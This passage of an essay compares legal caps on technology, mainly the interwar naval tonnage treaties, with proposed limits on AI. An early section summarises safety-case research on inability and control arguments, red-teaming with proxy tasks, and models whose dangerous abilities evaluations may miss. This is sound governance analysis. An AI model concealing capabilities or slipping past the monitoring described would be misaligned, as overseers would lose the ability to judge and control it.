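# Legal Caps on Dangerous Technologies: What Past Limits Suggest for AI

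## What a performance cap is and where it has been tried

A performance cap limits the power, size or ability of a technology without banning it. In 1922, the great naval powers agreed to build no battleships heavier than 35,000 tons. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit each underground nuclear test to a yield (the energy it releases) of 150 kilotons, equal to 150,000 tons of TNT. Governments have also limited uranium enrichment in Iran, the range of missiles in Iraq, and the power of the computers and AI chips that companies may export. Limits in biology apply to kinds of experiment. They first covered research on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different sources, and later extended to gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties.

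In late 2026, leading AI companies began to propose limits on their own products. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted common limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behavior (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*).

### Caps, bans and other limits

Governments can restrict a technology in several ways, and a single treaty can use most of them. The United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan did so in the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 (text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

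Articles V and VI of the treaty set the cap. No capital ship, the treaty's term for battleships and other heavy warships apart from aircraft carriers, could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun with a bore wider than 16 inches. These limits applied to each ship, however many a navy had.

A limit on numbers restricts the total. Article IV gave the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of replacement capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. At 35,000 tons a ship, that allowed fifteen ships each for the United States and the British Empire, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. Without the cap on each ship's size, a navy could have put its whole allowance into a few giant ships, and without the limit on the total, it could have built any number of ships of the maximum size.

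A temporary moratorium stops an activity for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The five powers agreed not to lay down new capital ships for ten years from November 12, 1921, with a few listed exceptions. A procedural rule sets steps people must take without capping performance. For example, each power had to tell the others when it laid the keel of a replacement ship and report the ship's tonnage and main dimensions.

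Many well-known AI "thresholds" are procedural rules rather than caps. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it, and a US executive order set reporting thresholds at 10<sup>26</sup>. Neither rule forbade larger models. President Trump revoked the US order in January 2025, so only the European threshold still imposes duties.

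A ban prohibits an activity altogether. A 1963 treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, according to the U.S. Department of State's page *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*. It does not ban underground tests, but the two superpowers capped those in 1974. In the treaty text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), each side agreed not to carry out any underground weapon test above 150 kilotons.

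States can also ban a purpose without limiting performance. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the ban on blinding laser weapons sets no limit on a laser's power. It covers lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. A cap on power would have needed updating as the technology changed, and the ban avoided that problem. Some proposals combine different types of limits. A US bill described in Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) would combine a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary halt on certain advanced models.

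A funding condition is weaker than any of these. The government leaves the activity legal but funds it only on certain terms, so a laboratory that doesn't take the money isn't bound by them. Most limits on gain-of-function research are funding conditions.

### Why almost every cap limits a proxy

The negotiators of the 1922 naval treaty limited ships' tonnage and the caliber of their guns because a treaty could not effectively limit danger directly. A battleship's fighting power depends on its armor, gunnery, crew and enemy, and cannot be known until a battle. Tonnage is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that a rule limits in place of the danger itself.

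Even a simple proxy needs a careful definition. The treaty measured ships by "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Two ships with the same treaty tonnage could therefore have quite different weights when they put to sea.

The strongest reason for using proxies is that other parties must be able to see whether a state has complied. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about AI in weapons could regulate size, weight, endurance or payload, which outsiders can observe, instead of software, which they cannot. Their example is a swarm of small armed drones. A rule that banned only the "smart" ones would be very hard to verify, so states might ban all small armed drones. Cold War treaties similarly limited or banned whole classes of missile, although the real worry was the nuclear warheads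 that some of them might carry. The drawback is that such a rule also restricts weapons that caused little concern.

The same reasoning explains why people who want to limit AI propose limiting computing power. Keep the Future Human, a proposal for strict limits on advanced AI, concedes that capping the abilities of complex and unpredictable software worldwide seems close to impossible. It argues for a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network, because computation is much easier to control. It also admits that some powerful and dangerous systems might still stay below the cap.

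A cap on computation limits danger only indirectly, and the link between the two can change. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, a total fall of about 4,000 times. A cap set in 2012 would therefore have allowed, by 2021, a level of performance that had originally required about 4,000 times the permitted computation. Other AI tasks may not have followed the same curve, but a fixed cap becomes looser as engineers learn to do more with less computation.

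A cap could instead apply to dangerous abilities themselves. *AI Breakout Time* (2026), an essay on how to enforce a pause in AI development, lists this as one option, alongside freezing all companies at today's frontier and limiting how many AI chips any one entity may hold. This comes closer to the real concern, but it still relies on proxies, because someone has to choose the tests for whether a model has the ability.

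### The inability argument

Such tests already have a place in AI safety as part of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Developers of nuclear plants and aircraft also write safety cases.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI developer could make that a system is safe. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system can't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the system might do harm if left alone and relies on monitoring and other restraints to stop it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could do harm but claims that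 it reliably behaves as intended. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgment of AI advisors that people have good reason to believe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments in order as their systems grow more powerful.

In an inability argument, a red team (a group that plays the attacker) first lists the ways users or the AI system itself could cause a catastrophe. It then designs "proxy tasks", chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the attacks either. Next, the developer trains the model to do those tasks, for example on human demonstrations, to draw out any hidden ability. If the model still fails, that failure is the core of the developer's case. The developer must also show that this training brings out what the model can do, that the model will not gain the ability while in use, and that the red team is about as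 inventive as real attackers.

Clymer and colleagues think the last point is hard to justify, since attackers may wrap a model in helper software ("scaffolding") that the red team never thought of. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case includes a safety margin for a year of expected gains from better scaffolding and prompting, and for some further training. It requires a new safety case once improvements have used up the margin.

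Anthropic, another AI company, wrote in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* that current models' lack of capability is probably the cleanest argument that they will not cause a catastrophe, and that there is no obvious way to rule out certain threats once AI systems have sophisticated strategic abilities. Buhl and colleagues also wrote that developers do not yet know how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. These judgments were about the models and methods of 2024.

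That reasoning leads easily to a cap. If the most dependable safety argument stops holding as models improve, and its replacements are not ready, then developers should stop at the level where it still holds and go further only when another argument can replace it. Buhl and colleagues ask companies to write safety cases and governments to encourage them, but they do not propose a cap. One attraction of such a cap is that there is a reason for setting it at a particular level. It could also rise as knowledge improves.

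The first of two serious objections is that nobody can say precisely at what level a model becomes dangerous. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), current tests cannot establish an upper bound on what a model can do, so a model that fails every test for a dangerous ability may still have it. The cap would have to be set some way below the apparent danger point, and people would argue over how far.

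The other objection is that inability may not be the only argument worth relying on. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems. Monitoring was among the highest rated, although no argument earned full marks. Someone who thinks monitoring is good enough has little reason to stop at the point where inability arguments no longer hold, and much of the disagreement over this sort of cap is about whether monitoring is good enough.

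The term is also starting to be used more broadly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) counts a model's trained refusals as support for the claim that it cannot cause serious harm, whereas Clymer and colleagues' scheme puts refusals under trustworthiness. The narrower meaning is the useful one for a cap, since a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still be capable of doing so.

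### Four questions to ask of any cap

Past caps are easiest to compare by asking how the parties set the limit, how they checked compliance, how states or companies evaded the limit, and how the cap ended.

Setting a limit means deciding what to count and what the number should be. The number can come from existing hardware, from bargaining, or from a calculation that starts with the danger. The limits on Iran's uranium enrichment were calculated by working back from "breakout time", the time a state would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb.

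A cap can operate with very little checking. The Washington treaty had no inspectors, and the parties reported their own ships to one another. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests has stricter verification rules. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, these include seismic monitoring and a second method of measuring yield, both for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons.

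States can evade a limit without breaking it. Before the First World War, they outlawed poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles. As Lamberth and Scharre recount, Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, which the wording technically allowed. States can also compete in whatever the rule leaves out. In *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon argues that the 1922 limits pushed naval building into heavy cruisers and submarines, and he calls the ten-year halt on battleships a fiction.

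Drafters often include ways to suspend, exceed or end a cap. The Washington powers could suspend most of their obligations if they went to war, and any one of them could end the treaty for all five with two years' notice. Later naval agreements contained escalator clauses, which let parties exceed a limit if a state outside the treaty did. The London treaty of 1936, in the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, kept the 35,000-ton limit but made its new 14-inch limit on guns conditional.

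### The cases side by side

These cases differ in kind, so lessons from one do not automatically apply to another. The naval and nuclear limits were numbers in treaties between governments. The recombinant DNA limits began as a voluntary pause among scientists, and the gain-of-function limits are mostly conditions on public funding. The limits on Iran and Iraq each applied to a single state. An export ceiling restricts what sellers may ship in order to hold back a buyer who has not agreed to the limit.

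Lamberth and Scharre find that the legal status of an arms control agreement has little effect on its success, and that fear of retaliation in kind does more to make states comply. The 150-kiloton limit supports this finding. According to FAS, each superpower announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit, though neither had ratified the 1974 treaty, which entered into force only in December 1990. A companion treaty on peaceful explosions, such as those for engineering work, took effect the same day, according to another FAS page.

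The table sets out the treaty caps, with the American controls on AI chips as a contrast.

| Limit | Dates | Quantity and level | Legal form | Parties bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warships | Signed 1922; in force 1923 to 1936 | Standard displacement and gun caliber per ship: 35,000 tons and 16 inches for capital ships; 27,000 tons (33,000 for up to two ships) and 8 inches for aircraft carriers; 10,000 tons and 8 inches for most other warships | Treaty | United States, British Empire, France, Italy, Japan | Building shifted to heavy cruisers and submarines; Japan gave notice in December 1934 |
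| Underground nuclear weapon tests | Signed 1974; observed from 1976; in force from 1990 | Yield: 150 kilotons per test | Treaty, after 14 years of separate national pledges | United States, Soviet Union | Ratified after the two sides agreed on new verification rules |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | Agreed 1976; in force from 1990 | Yield: 150 kilotons per explosion, 1,500 per group | Treaty | United States, Soviet Union | Took effect together with the limit on weapon tests |
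| AI chips for China | From October 2022 | Access to high-end AI chips | US export controls | Makers and sellers of the chips, including makers abroad that use US equipment | Long-term effects still unclear when Lamberth and Scharre wrote |

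## Choosing what to count: the limits on warships, 1922 to 1938

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference on November 12, 1921, as a new naval race was starting. Japan was building a fleet of eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers, and the United States was talking of overtaking the Royal Navy, according to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a naval history blog article. Britain would normally have outbuilt both, but the First World War had left it nearly bankrupt. American voters had little enthusiasm for the race. According to a U.S. Navy history page, they turned against President Woodrow Wilson's agenda, which included a 1919 plan for more than fifty new first-line ships.

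Hughes surprised the delegates with a finished plan. The United States would scrap fifteen new capital ships, on which it had already spent more than $330 million, if Britain and Japan made similar sacrifices. To make this bargain, the three governments needed a common unit for comparing their fleets.

### Why the conference counted tons

Hughes told the conference that American naval experts considered the tonnage of capital ships a fair measure of a whole navy's strength, since a navy's smaller ships should bear a reasonable relation to its large ones. His proposal, which the US Senate published as Senate Document No. 77 (1921), used that measure and took each navy's existing strength as its starting point.

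The General Board, the US Navy's panel of senior advisers, had started from what it thought the country needed, a fleet equal to Britain's and twice the size of Japan's. It proposed ceilings of 1,000,000 tons of capital ships each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 for Japan, twice what Hughes offered, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones, and Naval Arms Limitation*. Limits based on need tend to leave every navy room to grow, and navies disagree about what each one needs. Hughes avoided that argument by starting from existing strength, which the delegates could work out by adding up ships. Diplomats also ran the conference and limited the admirals to technical advice, according to an account from the U.S. Naval Institute.

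Tonnage was a rough proxy for naval strength. The Spectator (1921) reported that Admiral Kato, speaking for Japan, accepted Hughes's plan in principle but wanted some changes to tonnage as a measure. In the early 1930s, Britain and the United States had the same number of capital ships, but the American ships carried over 35 percent more heavy guns, according to StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties*. Measured by the weight of shells the guns could fire, the American fleet had 110 percent of Britain's firepower and 173 percent of Japan's.

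The limit on gun caliber covered some of what the tonnage limit missed, and it also helped distinguish types of ship. The treaty, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, defines a capital ship as any warship other than a carrier that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun larger than 8 inches. Carriers could have no gun above 8 inches and no more than ten guns above 6 inches. Naval Gazing explains that without these limits, a navy could have built a battleship with a flight deck and called it a carrier.

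Some weapons stayed outside the limits. Hughes proposed no limit on naval aircraft, because navies could easily adapt commercial planes. He did propose limits on submarines, at 90,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 54,000 for Japan. Britain, which had recently suffered the German U-boat campaign, wanted to ban them outright. France led the opposition, and the conference set no limit on submarines.

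### Where the numbers came from

The 35,000-ton limit let each navy keep nearly all the ships it had but ruled out the larger ones on the way. The treaty lists the heaviest Japanese battleships, *Nagato* and *Mutsu*, at 33,800 tons each, and the American *Maryland* at 32,600. The four new ships that Britain agreed to give up would have averaged 43,000 tons, and the seven that Hughes wanted Japan to scrap would have averaged about 41,000. The 16-inch limit on guns worked the same way, since the newest American and Japanese battleships already carried guns of about that size.

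The one large exception was the British battlecruiser *Hood*, at 41,200 tons. The Spectator pointed out at once that *Hood*, already in service, exceeded the proposed limit. The treaty let Britain keep the ship and applied the limit only to new ships.

The fleet totals took longer to settle because they fixed the ranking of the three navies. Hughes offered 500,000 tons each to the United States and Britain and 300,000 to Japan. Japanese planners had calculated that they needed 70 percent of either rival's strength to win a war in the western Pacific, and Hughes's ratio gave them 60. Japan eventually accepted it in exchange for a clause that barred new bases and fortifications across most of the western Pacific. According to a reader's comment on the blog Naval Gazing, which the blog's author accepted as true, the Americans had read Japan's secret instructions and knew that its delegates could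 go as low as 60 percent.

A dispute over the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* then raised the totals. Hughes's plan would have scrapped the ship, which had entered service only weeks earlier. Schoolchildren had donated much of the money to build her, and the Japanese delegates feared that losing her would hurt public morale. Japan kept the ship and scrapped more of its older ones. In return, the United States finished two battleships that were over 90 percent complete, and Britain gained the right to build two new ones. The treaty raised Hughes's proposed ceilings to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, which preserved the ratio.

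The British and American fleets were still unequal when the treaty took effect. Britain kept 22 capital ships totaling 580,450 tons, and the United States kept 18 totaling 500,650. The ratio governed replacement ships, so parity would come gradually as old ships left service.

The carrier limits rested on much less experience. Hughes had proposed 80,000 tons of carriers each for the United States and Britain and 48,000 for Japan. The treaty raised these to 135,000 and 81,000 and gave France and Italy 60,000 each. It also let each power build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons and, to save money, use hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States converted *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*. The drafters classed every existing carrier as "experimental" so that a navy could replace it at any age.

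Hughes had proposed capping the combined tonnage of cruisers and other smaller surface warships at 450,000 tons each for the two largest navies and 270,000 for Japan. Britain refused because it believed it needed 70 cruisers to protect its empire's trade, far more than the Americans or Japanese wanted it to have. The quarrel grew so heated that the delegates dropped every limit on the number or total tonnage of cruisers. They kept only a limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns for each ship, based on the British *Hawkins* class.

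### Weighing a ship without its fuel

A warship's weight changes by hundreds or thousands of tons as it fills and empties its tanks, so the delegates had to decide in what state to weigh it. The obvious method was to count fuel, water, ammunition and provisions at a fixed level, such as full, two-thirds or half. The Americans objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific and needed far more fuel than ships like Italy's, which were built for the Mediterranean. If fuel counted, an American ship of a given treaty tonnage would have less weight left for guns and armor.

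The delegates settled on standard displacement, which measured a ship "without fuel or reserve feed water on board". Feed water is the fresh water that a steamship's boilers turn into steam.

An invented example shows what the Americans gained. Two navies each build a cruiser under a 10,000-ton limit. The long-range cruiser carries 2,500 tons of fuel and reserve feed water, and the short-range cruiser carries 1,000. The table shows how much weight each counting rule leaves each ship for its hull, engines, armor, guns and stores.

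| Share of fuel and feed water that counts | Left for the long-range cruiser (tons) | Left for the short-range cruiser (tons) | Gap (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,500 | 9,000 | 1,500 |
| Two-thirds | 8,333 | 9,333 | 1,000 |
| Half | 8,750 | 9,500 | 750 |
| None (standard displacement) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

The treaty's rule counts both ships as 10,000 tons, although with full tanks the long-range cruiser weighs 12,500 tons and the short-range cruiser 11,000. Range still uses up some of the long-range ship's tonnage limit, because the ship needs a bigger hull to hold the fuel and the hull's weight counts. Naval Gazing therefore judges that the American ship would still have been weaker, though in a much more even fight.

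One drawback of the compromise was that, as Naval Gazing points out, no ship was ever actually in standard condition. A foreign officer who watched a cruiser leave port did not know how much fuel it carried, so he could not read its treaty weight from the waterline. Ships already in service complicated the figures further, since each navy kept the weights it had recorded under its own national system.

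### What other navies could check

Checks on the limits began with each country's own reports. The 1922 treaty required the owner of each replacement capital ship or carrier to report its tonnage, its length and beam at the waterline, and its average draft (the depth of the hull below the water), and to send the figures again on completion. It did not require these figures for cruisers that a navy built for itself. The London treaty of 1930 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) extended the duty to most smaller warships and gave each party a month to report.

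The dimensions mattered because other navies could use them to check the declared weight. A floating ship weighs as much as the water it displaces, and a ton of seawater takes up about 35 cubic feet. Suppose a hull is 600 feet long and 60 feet wide, draws 20 feet, and fills about half of a box of those dimensions. It displaces about 360,000 cubic feet of water, so it weighs about 10,300 tons. If the same hull actually draws 24 feet, it weighs about 12,300 tons.

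Naval attachés and other observers could estimate a ship's length and beam from a distance, but draft was harder to judge because it lies under water and varies with the load. Naval Gazing, in a reply to a reader, estimated that a navy could hide perhaps 30 percent of extra weight by reporting a false draft, and that anything beyond that would look increasingly suspicious. On that estimate, a navy could have passed off a 13,000-ton ship as a 10,000-ton one, but not a 20,000-ton ship.

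No party had the right to enter another's shipyards or weigh its ships, so a government that suspected a false declaration had to rely on its own spies and observers for proof. Even a well-founded suspicion was hard to act on, because accusing a government of cheating meant accusing it of breaking international law. Such an accusation would have consequences far beyond naval affairs and needed solid evidence, which the accuser did not have. The historian Matthew Wright makes this point in a 2018 article for Navy General Board, a naval history site unconnected with the American admirals' board.

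The 1936 London treaty (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*) made reporting much stricter. Each party had to disclose its yearly building program to the others in confidence. At least four months before laying a keel, it also had to give them the ship's displacement, dimensions, armament, designed horsepower and designed speed. If the design changed significantly before building began, the four months started again. Power and speed gave naval architects another way to check a declared displacement, because a heavier ship needs more power to reach the same speed. But Japan never signed, so the rules did not apply to the navy that other governments most wanted to watch.

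### False weights

Japan, Italy and Germany all cheated extensively on tonnage, according to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019). Its typical example is a "10,000-ton" cruiser that actually weighed about 12,000 tons, 20 percent over the limit.

Italy, Japan and Germany accepted the limits by different routes. Italy signed the 1922 treaty, so the limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns applied to its heavy cruisers. Japan signed it too, and also accepted the 1930 limits on the total size of its cruiser force. Germany was outside the Washington system, but in 1935 Britain agreed that it could build up to 35 percent of British naval strength if it kept to the Washington and London rules. The 35,000-ton limit therefore applied to the battleship *Bismarck*, which Germany built thousands of tons heavier.

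Naval Gazing calls Japan's *Mogami* class probably the most egregious violator of all. These ships carried 6-inch guns and counted as light cruisers, for which the 1930 treaty allowed Japan 100,450 tons. A navy that declares 12,000-ton ships as 10,000 tons gets stronger ships and can also fit ten of them into that allowance instead of eight.

Battleships followed the same pattern. By the mid-1930s Britain, France, the United States, Italy, Japan and Germany were all designing or building new ones. According to Wright's account for Navy General Board, only Britain, France and the United States felt they had to meet the limits.

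Outside estimates of a ship's size could be far too low, as they later were for Japan's *Yamato*-class battleships. Japan began building them after its treaty obligations ended with 1936, so their size broke no agreement. Japanese diplomats hinted at 40,000 tons, and the American and British governments believed the ships would be at least 43,000. Wright puts them at more than 69,000. Other accounts give figures several thousand tons lower, but still far above the Western estimate.

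### Designing to the definition

A navy could also keep to the words of the treaty and still get a more powerful ship. The United States did this with *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, two conversions that could not be made into effective carriers at 33,000 tons. The treaty let powers add up to 3,000 tons to existing ships to protect them against air and submarine attack, and the Americans argued that this allowance also covered the conversions. According to Naval Gazing, the navy listed the ships at 33,000 tons with an asterisk for nearly their whole careers, though they displaced 36,000.

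Other dodges depended on what counted as part of a ship ready for sea. The following examples come from comments by readers and the author under the Naval Gazing article, and are less reliable than the article itself. In one, the US Navy relabeled half of the ammunition storage in a class of cruisers as an emergency reserve, so that the shells no longer counted. In another, designers left the compartments that protected a ship against torpedoes dry most of the time, so that the liquid they would hold in wartime did not count toward the official weight. In a third, the designers of the *Mogami* class reportedly gave the 6-inch gun turrets mountings of the same diameter as those for 8-inch turrets, which would let Japan turn light cruisers into heavy ones by changing the guns.

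Limits on modernizing old ships led to an honest disagreement. The treaty barred changes to the caliber, number or general type of mounting of a ship's main guns. As aiming improved, navies wanted to tilt their guns higher to shoot farther. The British thought the treaty allowed this, and the Americans, who at first thought it was banned, later agreed. Higher elevation made an old battleship more dangerous without changing anything the treaty counted.

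Drafters responded by adding definitions. The 1922 treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers fell outside the carrier limits. In 1930 the parties changed the definition to any ship built only to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". By 1936 there were seven ship types, several with subtypes, and a ship counted as an auxiliary vessel only if it lacked seven features, including torpedo tubes and armor plate. The 1936 treaty also banned new capital ships of the main type below 17,500 tons until 1943. The parties had stopped building heavy cruisers, and without this rule a navy might have built an oversized one and called it a small battleship. Critics of proposed AI limits similarly worry that developers will satisfy the chosen measure without serving its purpose.

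### The competition moves into cruisers

The 1922 treaty did not limit how many cruisers a navy could build, so the naval powers competed in cruisers. Krepon's complaint that the battleship holiday was a fiction rests on this. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, a limit that began as the size of one British class. Navies soon treated these maximums as the normal specification. They called the resulting ship a "treaty cruiser", and few wanted to face a rival's with something smaller.

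Britain suffered most from this, because it wanted many ships and could not afford to make them all large. At a conference in Geneva in 1927, it proposed dividing cruisers into a heavy type (the existing treaty cruiser) and a light type of 7,500 tons with 6-inch guns. Seventy ships of the light type would have come to 525,000 tons. The Americans proposed a limit of around 250,000 tons for all cruisers, enough for twenty-five of the largest size. Japan cared less about the types and wanted its 70 percent ratio. For most of the conference, the British and American delegations failed to address each other's arguments, and it ended without an agreement.

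The Depression made the next attempt easier because every government was short of money. At London in 1930, Britain, Japan and the United States divided cruisers into those with guns larger than 6.1 inches in calibre and those with smaller guns, and limited each group.

| Limit in the 1930 treaty | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers: number | 18 | 15 | 12 |
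| Heavy cruisers: total tons | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers: total tons | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers: total tons | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines: total tons | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The treaty let the United States give up any of its last three heavy cruisers and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each one. The negotiators appear to have worked backward to that figure from equal total tonnage with Britain, not from a comparison of fighting power. With all three substitutions, the United States would have had 15 heavy cruisers of 10,000 tons each, its basic allowance of 143,500 tons of light cruisers, and another 45,498 tons of light cruisers from the exchange. That comes to 338,998 tons, and the British total for both types was 339,000.

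Japan had also improved its position. It won 70 percent of the American allowance in light cruisers and destroyers and parity in submarines, but stayed near 60 percent in heavy cruisers.

The 1930 treaty did not lower the 10,000-ton limit for light cruisers, so navies built light cruisers as large as heavy ones, such as the American *Brooklyn* class and Japan's *Mogami* class. The remaining parties did not lower the limit for new cruisers to 8,000 tons until 1936, after Japan had left. France and Italy refused the 1930 cruiser limits because both were experimenting with ships between a destroyer and a cruiser.

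Hedley Bull, an Oxford political scientist, later argued that limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on aircraft carriers and submarines. He warned that if American and Soviet negotiators limited only intercontinental missiles, they might likewise stimulate work on other weapons. Ernest May recounts this warning in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*.

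### How the limits came apart

At London in 1930 the parties also extended the ban on new battleships for five years, through 1936, and scrapped or disarmed more old ones, leaving 15 capital ships each for Britain and the United States and nine for Japan. Because France and Italy had stayed out of the cruiser limits, the other three added an escalator clause. Each of the three could decide for itself, without review by an outside body, that new ships built by a country outside those limits endangered its security. It could then increase its own tonnage after telling the other two by how much, and they could make proportionate increases.

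Pressure on the limits was growing by 1934. Italy began two new battleships that year, France answered with *Richelieu* in 1935, and Germany laid down *Gneisenau*. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that would end the Washington treaty. At the next London conference, Japanese delegates proposed abolishing battleships and carriers as "offensive weapons" and giving Japan full parity in cruisers and smaller craft. When Britain and the United States refused to change the ratio, the Japanese walked out.

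Without Japan, the other powers gave up limits on total tonnage. The treaty that Britain, France and the United States signed in March 1936 limited only the size and guns of each ship, so any signatory could build as many battleships as it liked. In the *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936), Davis, who had led the American delegation, called it regrettable but unavoidable that Japan and Italy had not yet signed and that the treaty did not reduce total tonnage. Hall (1982), an Oxford thesis on the naval treaties, dates the end of naval limitation to 1936. That is accurate for limits on fleet size, but the limits on individual ships lasted a little longer.

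Those limits could be relaxed in two ways, which people often confuse. One concerned guns. The new treaty lowered the limit for battleships from 16 inches to 14, at Britain's request, but the limit would go back to 16 if any of the five Washington powers failed to accept 14 by April 1, 1937. Japan was unlikely to agree, but its diplomats would not say so in advance. Britain suffered most from the lower limit because it had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936, and it built all five *King George V* class ships with 14-inch guns. Japan refused in April 1937, and the Americans, who were working to a later schedule, were able to give their *North Carolina* class 16-inch guns.

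The other way to relax the limits was a new escalator clause. If a state outside the treaty ordered, built or bought a ship above the limits, any party could announce that it meant to exceed them too. The parties then had to consult and try to keep the increase small. After three months each could act independently, unless they had agreed otherwise. Wright's article for Navy General Board describes such departures as needing everyone's consent, but the treaty text in NavWeaps does not require it. The delay gave the parties a reason to agree on a new limit before anyone acted alone.

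The parties used that delay in 1938. Japan, no longer bound to report its ships, had told nobody what it was building, so they had to act on suspicion and estimates. Talks began on March 31. The Americans wanted a limit of at least 45,000 tons because they were planning faster battleships, and their early designs came to just over 49,000. The British preferred about 40,000. Their admirals pointed out that a 45,000-ton ship built to British requirements would be more than 110 feet wide, too wide for any navy dockyard at home. Their chief designer thought they could accept 43,000 if pushed.

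The Americans prevailed, and in a protocol of June 30, 1938, the three governments raised the limit to 45,000 tons. The United States built its *Iowa* class to the new limit, and Britain designed its *Lion* class at about 40,550 tons, close to the most its docks could handle. The treaty was meant to last until the end of 1942, with a conference in 1941 to negotiate its replacement. After war began in 1939, its limits no longer restrained anyone, and nearly all the battleships designed under the treaties entered service overweight, according to Naval Gazing.

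### Whether only the honest paid

Critics of the treaties say that they constrained the countries that obeyed them. Goldstein and Maurer, introducing their volume, argue that the naval limits kept Britain and the United States from rearming quickly enough in the 1930s. Many naval officers had complained from the start that a fleet should match the threats it faces, not a fixed ratio.

In the United States, at least, the limits did not hold back shipbuilding, because the navy stayed below them. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation at London in 1930, later blamed Congress and the president, with the public behind them, for the lack of new ships. Krepon's figures in Arms Control Wonk support him. In 1936, when the London treaty of 1930 was about to expire, the United States did not plan to reach even the permitted strength until 1942.

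Cheating also gave less of an advantage than it sounds. Naval Gazing argues that facing a 12,000-ton enemy cruiser instead of a 10,000-ton one was a real disadvantage, but that a 20,000-ton ship with 10-inch guns would have been much worse. A navy that wanted to hide its cheating had to stay fairly close to the declared tonnage. This argument is strongest for cruisers, which navies built in large numbers while the limits held, and weaker for battleships, where a few thousand hidden tons could add a good deal of armor.

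Critics have a better case on industry. Naval Gazing concedes that the long pause in battleship building badly damaged Britain's private shipbuilders. Admiral David Beatty, one of the British delegates in 1921, had argued for slow, continuous construction to avoid this. When Britain tried to expand its program in 1936 and 1937, the main practical bottleneck was the time it took to make heavy guns, and the Admiralty considered building a battleship around stored guns from the First World War. Britain's honesty about gun caliber also hurt it, but that was because the treaty's deadline favored slower builders.

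The limits also kept some ships from being built. Krepon puts the capital ships given up under the Washington treaty at 771,000 tons for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan. How much this really saved is disputed. Naval Gazing argues that Britain mostly took diplomatic credit for scrapping ships it could no longer man or pay for. A reader replies that Britain would have kept many of them, and that the United States gained a parity with Britain that Congress would probably never have funded. The new ships are better evidence of a saving than the old ones, because some of the American ships that Hughes offered to scrap were 60 to 80 percent complete, and a navy does not usually give up such ships without getting something in return.

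Japan also had strong reasons to want relief. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), an American commentary, claimed that Japan had been spending nearly half of its national revenue on its navy. Japan's economy was only 18 percent the size of America's, by Naval Gazing's figure, yet the treaty allowed it 60 percent of the American tonnage. In an unlimited race it would probably have fallen much further behind, as it did once war began. The treaties therefore restrained America's potential more than Japan's, but Japan's leaders still came to resent the ratio enough to leave.

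The limits did delay the race. Apart from the two ships Britain gained in 1922, the big three laid down no battleships until the 1936 programs. Historians have disagreed since about what to learn from that. Harold and Margaret Sprout, whose 1940 book was the first serious history of the conference, thought the treaties had prevented a new arms race but relied too much on hope, and that future agreements should spell out the details and police them. In the early Cold War, May writes, skeptics of international control over nuclear weapons cited the naval treaties as evidence that any such agreement needed tight enforcement.

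## Choosing the number: the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

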